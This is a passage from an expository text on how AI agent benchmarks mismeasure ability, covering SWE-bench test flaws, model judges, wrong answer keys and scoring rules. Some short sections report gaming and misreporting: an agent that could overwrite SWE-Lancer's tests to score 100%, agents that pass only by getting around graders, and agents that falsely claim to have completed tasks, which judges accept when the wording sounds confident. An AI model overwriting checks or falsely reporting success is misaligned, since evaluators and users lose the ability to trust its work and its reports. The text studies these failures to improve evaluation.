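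### Multiplying validity across the layers of a test

An agent benchmark can go wrong in its tasks, its simulated users and its grading, and it would be convenient to have one figure for the combined damage. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes an upper bound:

*V*total ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

*V*₁ measures how closely the benchmark's mix of tasks matches an ideal mix for the ability, from 0 when they have nothing in common to 1 when they are identical. *V*₂ measures how closely an agent's results with simulated users agree with its results with real people. *V*₃ is a coefficient of agreement between raters, measured against an independent human reference. If the layers lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, the bound is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42. Caban suggests that nobody should base a consequential decision on a benchmark whose bound is 0.50 or lower without independent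 validation, and that developers should redesign a benchmark whose bound is 0.30 or lower.

The general warning is sound, since three moderate faults can together do more damage than you would expect from any one of them. The formula is harder to defend. Its factors are a distance between distributions, a correlation and an agreement coefficient. Caban does not define *V*total separately from their product, so no experiment could show that the bound is wrong. He calls the formula a conceptual model and "explicitly not a proved theorem", and supports it by analogy with a signal that gets noisier at each stage.

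The published inputs are also unreliable. For τ-bench, Caban sets *V*₁ at 0.62 by subtracting the silent agent's 38% from 1. He labels the result "retail", but the 38% comes from the airline tasks, and the same subtraction for retail would give 0.94. For SWE-bench he uses 0.59 because, he says, better tests changed 41% of the Verified leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues, whom he cites for this, put the figure for Verified at 24%, which would make *V*₁ 0.76. Caban acknowledges that they count this as a fault in grading, not in the tasks, so multiplying *V*₁ by a separate factor for grading would count it twice.

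The valid share of a score depends on the score itself, so a single figure for the benchmark, such as 1 − *b*, cannot give it for every agent, even with the correct inputs. By the score equation with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.38, an agent that scores 50% can do the task in only about 39% of the cases where it passes. For an agent that scores 90%, the figure is about 93%.

Caban concludes that *V*₃ is undefined for τ-bench, SWE-bench and OSWorld (a benchmark of ordinary computer use) because all three grade with fixed rules, so there is no second rater to agree or disagree. WebArena uses a model judge for some tasks, but nobody has published a comparison of that judge with human graders. He therefore calculates no total for any of these benchmarks and warns against inventing one. He is right to hold back, but this means he never applies the formula to the benchmarks he chose to illustrate it.

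The assumption of independence needs the closest look, because a multiplication rule does hold under a suitable version of it. Suppose a capable system does the task with probability *c* and an incapable one does it with probability *d*, perhaps through a shortcut. The grader passes finished tasks with probability *g* and unfinished ones with probability *h*. If the grader's decision depends only on whether the task was done, then

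*a* = *cg* + (1 − *c*)*h* and *b* = *dg* + (1 − *d*)*h*,

and subtracting gives

*a* − *b* = (*c* − *d*)(*g* − *h*).

The test's power to separate capable from incapable systems is the task's contribution multiplied by the grader's. Both contributions are differences between pass rates, which an agreement coefficient does not measure.

When the grader's errors depend on which agent is taking the test, the product can be too high or too low. Caban considers the case where it is too high. If models from one company write the tasks, play the users and grade the results, their shared biases may make the true validity lower than the separate estimates suggest. He holds that the product is still a valid upper limit.

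But dependence can also make a test separate the groups better than the product suggests. In an imagined driving test, the task is to reach the end of a route in a car that can partly drive itself. Of the candidates who can drive, 90% arrive by their own driving, and 40% of the others arrive because the car drove. The examiner passes only people who drove themselves. If half the candidates can drive, 65% of all candidates arrive and 45% pass. Measured against the stated task, the examiner therefore passes only 69% of those who completed it and nobody who did not. The task separates the two groups by 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the product is 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.35. The real separation is 0.9, because 90% of the drivers pass and none of the non-drivers do. It is higher than the product because the examiner's false rejects were all people who had relied on the car.

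Measuring *a* and *b* directly for the whole test avoids the problem, but it requires agents already known, from evidence other than the test, to have or lack the ability. Trivial agents are easy to run and known to lack it, but they represent only one kind of incapable agent. Agents that certainly have the ability are much harder to find.

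## Software tests as success criteria

For each task, programming benchmarks include code that a human programmer wrote and the software project accepted. This code is a partial substitute for an agent that certainly has the ability being tested. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of an issue (a report of a fault or missing feature) and the project's code from before anyone dealt with it. The grader uses the tests that came with the programmer's fix.

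### How SWE-bench grades a change

The agent reads the issue and the old code and writes a patch, a set of edits. It does not see the tests. As OpenAI explains, the grader then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes before and after the fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. An attempt passes only if every test in both sets passes.

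An agent that does nothing scores zero, because the first set of tests still fails. The programmer's own fix always passes. The criterion is therefore correct in these two cases for every task, but it can still pass other patches that are wrong or fail ones that are right.

Suppose a calendar program has a function, `february_days`, that returns 28 for every year. A user reports that it gives the wrong answer for leap years. The programmer fixes it by applying the full rule, which counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year except century years not divisible by 400. The project already has a test for 2023, and she adds one for 2024.

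| Patch | 2024 (tested) | 2023 (tested) | 1900 (not tested) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28, wrong | 28 | 28 | Fail |
| Always return 29 | 29 | 29, wrong | 29, wrong | Fail |
| Return 29 if the year is divisible by 4 | 29 | 28 | 29, wrong | Pass |
| Apply the full rule | 29 | 28 | 28 | Pass |

The third patch is a false accept. A test for 1900 would catch it, and no correct patch would fail that test.

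Now suppose the programmer put the rule in a new function called `is_leap`, and her test file imports that function. An agent that writes the same rule inside `february_days` has fixed the bug, but the import fails, and so does every test in the file. This is a false reject, because the issue never mentioned the name `is_leap`. A correct fix could also be rejected if she repaired an unrelated fault in the length of April as well and her tests check both months.

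### Wrong patches that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched SWE-bench for missing tests like the one for 1900. They had GPT-4o read each issue, the existing tests and the code, choose a place for a new test, and write it. They then ran the new tests on the programmer's fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were too weak.

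One weak test was in seaborn, a library for drawing charts. To resolve the issue, a patch had to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in either of two lists, *x* and *y*. The original test covered only the case where both lists had missing values. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only *x* had missing data.

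The researchers found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (7.7%), a smaller set of self-contained bug fixes, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%). These figures count tasks where a wrong patch can pass, not the share of passes that are wrong. On the 26 Verified tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 agent patches that had passed (15.7%). On the 23 Lite tasks, they rejected 170 of 599 (28.4%). The method works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed, about 82% of Verified at the time, so 5.2% is best read as a minimum.

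The program that reads the test results also had a fault. It searches a log for each test's name, and when an entry ran over two lines, it could record the wrong line as the name. Correcting the fault changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches that had passed.

After both repairs, 11 of the 45 Verified leaderboard entries that Yu and colleagues could check changed rank (24%), as did 18 of 44 entries on Lite (41%). The 24% that Zhu and colleagues report for the top 50 comes from the Verified result.

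The scores moved much less than the ranks. The leading agent on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied. The repairs removed 169 passes from Verified, an average of fewer than four per entry, or about 0.75 percentage points. Many ranks changed because the entries' scores were so close. The rank changes matter to a buyer comparing two neighbouring agents, but the repairs hardly affect an estimate of how many of these tasks agents can do.

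Weak tests cause larger errors in KernelBench, where agents write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The grader feeds random arrays of numbers to the agent's kernel and to a reference program and compares the results. The numbers vary, but the arrays' shape and memory layout stay the same. A kernel that works only for that shape can therefore pass, however many random arrays the grader tries. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier project and found that this check had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

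That number describes one collection of kernels, and another agent's kernels might do better or worse. It also rests on the assumption that a kernel should work for arrays of other shapes. If a user needs only one shape, a kernel that handles just that shape is enough.

The choice of test inputs can also make a test useless. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, turns every negative number into zero, so if all the inputs are negative, a kernel that always returns zeros will pass.

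Tests also have to be protected from the agent. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list and overwrite the archive's files without the password. An agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified largely because the original tests rejected correct solutions. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one.

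They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, requiring a detail of the original fix that a correct patch could do without. For example, the test file for a task from pylint, a Python code checker, imports a function called `get_annotation` that the issue doesn't mention, so a patch without that function fails even if it works. In 26 tasks the tests were too wide, checking behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original fix covered three bugs. The issue describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

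The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 kept failing. Tests that reject correct patches make a model fail repeatedly, so they should be more common in these tasks than in the ones o3 solved. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. This is probably an underestimate, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and some of their tests may reject correct patches that o3 happened not to write. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, which is too low if the engineers were right.

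If all 82 tasks were impossible, even a perfect programmer could score no more than 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and the later Django version that introduced it, so the model had probably seen the release notes in training. On a task like this, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where a better programmer fails. In the score equation, *b* may then be higher than *a*, and a pass is better evidence of memorization than of programming skill.

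Tests can also reject correct work because they don't run properly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks for this reason. Some tests need network access, for example, and some projects need versions of other software that conflict with the ones the task specifies.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, when it published the Verified audit in February 2026. It withdrew that advice in July, after auditing the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In the first review, a researcher judged each task after AI agents had investigated it, and found 200 broken. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, which gave a count of 249.

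These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, or 70% and 87% of the 286 flagged tasks. OpenAI's overall estimate for Pro, about 30%, is also a share of all tasks, so the comparable figure for Verified is 16.4%, although neither audit examined the remaining tasks as closely.

The second audit also defines "broken" more broadly, including tests that check too little and so produce false accepts. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers chose it as the most common fault for 9.4%. Part of the 30% therefore makes scores too high.

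A model can still pass a task classed as "broken". The best pass rate OpenAI cites for Pro is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the agent review's count, 531 tasks were not broken, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. It may have guessed the missing details, benefited from weak tests or reproduced the original fixes from its training data, but the score alone does not show which.

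### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Software maintainers both test and read a patch before deciding whether to merge it into the project's code. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, compared tests with this kind of review. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

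METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge. Four had passed the tests, but one of these got the main function wrong, so it was a false accept. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a patch that had passed, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original programmers had spent on each task. These estimates are rough, because they rest on four patches and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

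In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. ("PR" stands for pull request, a proposal to merge a patch.) METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. The maintainers could not run tests, but they knew the patches had passed some. METR asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests. In the main comparison, METR counted any patch that failed SWE-bench's grader as rejected.

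The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench scores, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

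The adjustment applies the correction from the score equation with *a* = 0.68 and *b* = 0. It assumes that maintainers reject good patches from models as often as good patches from people, and never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a rate of 34% would correspond to (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, and the gap would be wider.

METR also used both criteria to estimate the length of tasks that a model can do half the time, measured by how long they take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The exact lengths are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, but METR considers the large difference robust. It found only weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores.

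Whether maintainer acceptance is a better criterion than passing the tests depends on why the maintainers refused a patch. Some patches passed the tests but did not fix the issue or broke other code, and the maintainers caught these errors. Maintainers refused others only for code quality, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. An agent could fix the calendar bug by copying the full leap-year rule into three files. If the task is to fix the bug, that patch should pass. The maintainer, who has to look after the three copies, is judging a different task, which also requires knowing how the project organises its code.

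Test results and maintainer acceptance can show different amounts of progress. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Many of its attempts failed only on code quality, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. This is real progress in fixing bugs, but almost none of it shows up in acceptance rates.

It is unclear how much of the 24-point gap comes from false accepts. With their generated tests, Yu and colleagues lowered the average Verified score by less than one point, which suggests that code quality accounts for a good part of the gap. But they tested older agents, and their tests must have missed some faults that a maintainer would notice.

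A maintainer and a narrow test can both reject a patch over an unstated requirement, but they differ in whether the agent could have found out what was required. A competent programmer can learn a project's style from the surrounding code, but can't work out that a test requires a new function to be called `get_annotation`. OpenAI used a similar distinction in its audit of Pro, counting a missing requirement as a fault only if a solver could not reasonably infer it.

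The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench's grader, covering 27 issues, and found that the grader had rejected valid work on only one issue (3.7%). This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit of Verified, which counted tasks whose tests would reject some correct patches, while METR counted issues where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. Overly narrow tests can still correctly reject a bad patch. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even if it had been random, one such case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

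METR does not conclude that the models are unable to satisfy maintainers. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and revise their work, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. A maintainer's refusal over style is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, though it does show that the patch still needs work. A company choosing a coding tool has good reason to prefer maintainer acceptance as a criterion, but an evaluator testing for dangerous skills should usually prefer whether the code works, because an attacker doesn't need a maintainer's approval.

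### Tasks that no agent passes

Designers of new benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail, but models also fail tasks that are broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines records from the making of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. The records cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. No agent passed 125 of the tasks, excluding runs in which the researchers had told the agent to pass by any available route.

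They put the 125 tasks through a series of checks and assigned each one to the first category that fitted.

| Result of the checks | Tasks | Share of the 125 |
|---|---|---|
| The task author's reference solution fails | 14 | 11% |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 | 6% |
| Agents can pass only by getting around the grader | 4 | 3% |
| The reference solution passes and no check found a fault | 78 | 62% |
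| Too little evidence to decide | 21 | 17% |

So at least 26 of the tasks had faults that made their zero pass rate misleading, and 78 may be hard. Two tasks show that a score of zero can have different causes. On iron-codex, agents failed 33 times, and half of the failed runs produced more than 275,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). The reference solution works, so the task may well be too difficult for these agents. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts failed for technical reasons before the agent did any real work.

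Lue Chee Lip and colleagues call the 78 tasks "certified-unsolved candidates" and do not claim that they are hard. For 53 of them, the reference solution had run only once, so there is little evidence that those tasks work. Requiring at least two successful runs leaves 25 tasks.

Even repeated runs of the reference solution would not reveal a test that is too narrow. The pylint task from SWE-bench could pass all these checks because the original fix works and an empty patch fails, yet an agent that doesn't think of the name `get_annotation` fails every time. Some of the 78 tasks may have the same fault, so 78 is not a reliable estimate of the number of hard tasks.

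A low pass rate doesn't show whether a task is difficult or flawed. The benchmark's reviewers had rejected many proposed tasks, and Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a language model to sort them by reason. Agents passed tasks with unclear instructions 17% of the time on average, and tasks with broken or unstable setups 18%. A difficult task without these flaws could easily have the same pass rate.

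The researchers have proposed but not run an experiment in which an evaluator gives the agent small hints, one at a time, and keeps everything else the same. If one hint is enough for the agent to pass, the agent may have lacked a piece of information rather than the ability. On the pylint task, that hint would be the name of the function.

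## Answer matching, model judges and wrong answer keys

When a task calls for an answer instead of a program, the grader usually compares the reply with a reference answer, or key. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan Airport. The key is 63 minutes. The grader passed an agent that replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive takes 8, although those add up to 53.

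### Three ways to compare a reply with the key

Zhu and colleagues describe the three ways WebArena grades answers. Exact matching passes a reply only if it is identical to the key. Substring matching passes any reply that contains the key. A model judge is a language model that decides whether the reply agrees with the key. The table shows how each method grades a shortened version of the agent's answer and five invented replies. The judge's verdict in the top row is the one WebArena's judge gave, and the others are what a sound judge would decide.

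| Reply (key: "63 minutes") | Correct? | Exact match | Substring match | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "45 minutes on foot, then 8 minutes by car" | No | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "63 minutes" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "It takes 63 minutes." | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "1 hour 3 minutes" | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "53 minutes, not 63 minutes" | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "53 minutes, 58 minutes or 63 minutes" | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |

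Exact matching rejects correct replies that use extra words or a different unit. Substring matching allows extra words but ignores their meaning, so it accepts a reply that says the expected answer is wrong or lists it among several guesses. The τ-bench agent that prints all its data benefits from the same weakness.

Exact matching can also accept wrong answers, because some graders clean up a reply before comparing it. A grader that strips punctuation would turn "6.3 minutes" into "63 minutes" and pass it. Model judges can also both accept wrong answers and reject right ones. A judge that gets 45 + 8 wrong might also reject "1.05 hours", which equals 63 minutes.

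Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in WebArena's answer grading overstate agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, partly because an empty reply can pass "N/A" tasks. Kang's summary of the same work gives the lower figure as 1.6.

Rigid format rules cause the opposite error, marking correct answers wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Hynek Kydlíček and Greg Gandenberger, who found that unstated assumptions about the format of mathematics answers understated performance by 5.3%. The grader for the MATH dataset, for example, requires the answer to start with "Answer:", even if the instructions didn't include that requirement.

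Formulas are especially hard to match because they can be written in many equivalent forms. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from the benchmark PHYBench about the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top. Each ball has weight *P*. The answer key was (√6/18)*P*, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key, but PHYBench's grader, which measures how far apart two expressions are as written, gave it zero.

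Physicists reviewed 152 questions from PHYBench and two similar benchmarks, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They blamed the grader or the benchmark's own materials for 148 of the failures and the model for only 4. On the two benchmarks that grade by fixed rules, the grader caused most of the errors. On the third, UGPhysics, where a model judge helps with grading, the grader was at fault in only 3 of 22 cases. The judge probably recognised equivalent formulas that a fixed rule would have missed. But the physicists reviewed only failures, so the audit does not show how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

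### How to validate a model judge

To validate a judge, evaluators have people grade a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then compare the two. The simplest result to report is the share of replies on which they agree, but this can hide a serious fault when most of the replies are correct. Suppose people have graded 1,000 replies and found 900 correct:

| | Correct replies (900) | Wrong replies (100) |
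|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 882 | 60 |
| Judge fails | 18 | 40 |

The judge agrees with the people on 922 replies, or 92.2%, yet it accepts 60% of the wrong ones. A program that accepted every reply would reach 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the example, people pass 90% of replies and the judge passes 94.2%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.942 + 0.1 × 0.058, or about 85%, of the replies. They actually agree on 92.2%, so kappa is only about 0.47. The program that passes every reply gets a kappa of 0.

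Kappa still combines false accepts and false rejects in one number, so evaluators should also report the two rates separately. In the example, the false reject rate is 2% and the false accept rate is 60%. Evaluators can use these rates to estimate how the judge would score a different system. The system in the example scores 94.2%, about 4 points too high. If another system answered half the questions correctly and the judge made errors at the same rates, that system would score 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 79%, which is 29 points too high.

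The sample also needs enough wrong replies. A random 100 replies from the first system would contain only about 10 wrong ones. Even if the judge rejected all 10, its actual false accept rate could be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Evaluators can get more wrong replies from a weaker system, but Fiedler's results on MMLU-Pro suggest that a judge's error rates may differ between the two systems.

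Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, validated a simpler grader, a list of phrases that sorted failed attempts on τ²-bench by whether the agent claimed success or admitted failure. Advani had 200 of the attempts checked by hand, half from each group, and the phrase list matched the human labels in 91.5% of cases. With equal groups, chance agreement is about 50%, which gives a kappa of about 0.83, although Advani reports 0.86. GPT-5, given the same definitions, matched the human labels in only 83.5% of cases, so a list of phrases can be more accurate than a model on a narrow question like this one.

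### Judges that accept an agent's claim of success

Advani studied agents that say they have finished a task when the database shows they haven't, like the agent that claims to have booked a flight. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an agent says it has added a customer's request for a quiet hotel room, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

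Advani collected 9,876 attempts by eight models on τ²-bench, 1,730 of which failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent claimed to have done something it had not. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued that an action must have worked, rather than checking whether it had.

Five models then acted as judges. Advani used AUROC to measure how well they separated false claims from real successes. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random false claim as more likely to be a failure than a random real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 0.64 when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification instead. A simple classifier trained on the words agents used scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

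Advani thinks the judges relied on confident wording, and their ratings of failed attempts also support this. They gave these attempts much lower failure ratings when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure.

Some of Advani's other evidence is weaker. The best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in personal apps, but every attempt in that test had failed, so a judge that correctly rated all of them as failures would score about 0.5. Advani also reports that if people reviewed the 10% of τ²-bench attempts that looked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false claims using the classifier and only 13% using the best judge. But the accompanying precision figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's. In the judge's set, reviewing a tenth of the attempts could find at most about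 22% of the false claims.

The τ²-bench results also depend on the benchmark's own reference states, some of which are wrong. An agent that correctly did what the customer asked could be counted as making a false claim, and a judge that correctly passed it would be marked wrong. The five judges include older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer ones may do better. Still, the effect of confident wording is large enough that evaluators should test any new judge for it.

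Judges that look at screenshots have a similar problem, because the screen may not show what has changed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies the errors of judges that grade phone agents. In some cases, the judge wrongly rejects an attempt because the agent changed a setting with no visible sign, or because the evidence appeared on an earlier screen. In others, the judge wrongly accepts an attempt because the last screen looks right, although the agent overlooked a condition such as "cheapest" or did only part of the task.

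A safer design gives the judge less to decide. In Microsoft's benchmark, code checks the database to see whether the booking changed, regardless of what the agent claims. The judge answers only narrow questions about the agent's reply, such as whether it told the customer that a quiet room was subject to availability.

However, checking the database can have the same problems as exact matching. The expected entry in the quiet-room task is "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". If the agent can word the request freely, "Quiet room, not near elevators or ice machines" would serve the hotel just as well but fail the check.

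Another safeguard is majority voting. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, use models to label each piece of evidence by a majority of three votes, then apply fixed rules to reach the final verdict. If each vote has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But if all three votes are biased towards agents that sound confident, they will tend to be wrong together, and voting will help much less.

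### What a wrong key does to the highest possible score

Even a perfect grader gives the wrong verdict if the answer key is wrong. If a share *e* of the keys are wrong and the grader makes no other errors, a system that answers every question correctly will score only 1 − *e*. With 10% wrong keys, its score would be 90%, so a system that scored 88% might already be answering almost every question correctly.

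Wrong answer keys matter most when scores are already high. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined several older benchmarks on which models make few errors. On most of them, more than half of the apparent errors came from wrong labels or bad questions. After the researchers cleaned up the questions, almost every model still made some real mistakes, so a score near the maximum does not prove a system is perfect.

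Expert authors can also write many wrong keys, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take days. Models submit their answer as a short program that returns a number or formula, which avoids most difficulties with wording and layout. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12, leaving 338.

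If all 147 faults had made correct answers fail, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 58% on the old version. The real limit was probably higher, because a solver may still have found the expected answer despite some faults, such as an unclear sentence. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. We would expect this if strong and weak models had lost a similar share of their correct answers because of the faults.

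Humanity's Last Exam, which its 2025 paper of the same name presents as a test of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions at the limits of human knowledge, has had similar trouble with its answer keys. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for reading research papers, used such an agent and human experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the keys and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

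Selecting questions that the best models failed probably made this worse, because models nearly always fail a question with a wrong key. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions had wrong keys, and models failed all of these but only 20% of the sound ones. For every 100 submissions, the exam would keep 5 questions with wrong keys and 19 sound ones, so about 21% of its keys would be wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole exam, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. After the revision, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer key was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a sixth to a third of the set, far fewer than the number revised. Human experts made the final decisions, but models' answers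 were used as evidence in checking and repairing questions, so some of the gain could come from revising keys towards the answers models tend to give.

Ansari and colleagues report a much larger gain on the exam's physics questions, where GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The higher score came from removing questions, which cut the set from 202 to 116. The model passed about 96 questions per attempt before the correction and about 91 after it. Removing broken questions is reasonable, but the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. This favours the model, because flawed questions that it happened to pass could stay in the set.

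Their result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems about the theory of solids and other condensed matter, is more convincing. The physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them, and used the same grading method before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%, or about 12 more questions passed per attempt.

### Correcting a score for wrong keys

A wrong key can also cause false accepts, because a system may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. This makes it hard to correct a score without knowing how the system did on the faulty questions. Zhu and colleagues work through an example with BIRD, in which systems turn plain questions into database queries. They estimate that 11.65% of the keys are wrong and correct an observed score *p* with

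corrected score = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

For the top system, this lowers the score from 74.9% to 69.1%. The formula assumes that a system matches wrong keys as often as right ones, which would make many of its passes on the faulty questions false accepts. If the system never matched a wrong key, all its passes would come from the 88.35% of questions with right keys, and it would have answered about 85% of those correctly (74.9/88.35). Depending on how often the system matches wrong keys, the same error rate could therefore mean lowering the score by about 6 points or raising it by about 10. Checking the system's answers to the faulty questions would show which correction is closer.

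If a fraction *e* of the answer keys are wrong, a system can score above 1 − *e* only by matching some of the wrong keys. Many such matches would suggest memorisation, as did GPT-5.2's passes on nearly impossible SWE-bench tasks.

### Keys that go out of date

A reference that is right when a benchmark is released can stop working later. Some of OSWorld's browser tasks use live websites, and its grader finds information by looking for named elements on a page. Kang gives the example of a travel site that removed an element called "search-date". An agent could still choose the right date, but the grader recorded a failure because it couldn't find the element.

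Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, so even a perfect agent could pass only 33 (72%). They report that the faults lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, on this section by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so this figure is right only if UI-TARS would have passed all 13 on working websites.

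Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers freeze the test environment when they release a benchmark, as WebArena does with its copies of websites. Freezing keeps the answer key consistent with the pages, but as the web changes, the test will become a poorer measure of how an agent handles current websites.

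## Attempts, thresholds and partial credit

The same verdicts can produce very different scores, even when a benchmark has sound tasks, correct answer keys and a reliable grader. If a model passes a task on 3 of 10 attempts, the benchmark can give it full credit, 30%, or nothing because it failed at least once. The counting rule determines which score it gets, so the rule is as much a part of the success criterion as the answer key.

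### One pass in several attempts, or a pass every time

One common rule is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Its strict counterpart is τ-bench's pass^k, for which all k must pass. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

With *p* = 0.3 and four attempts, pass@4 is about 76% and pass^4 about 0.8%, for the same model on the same task.

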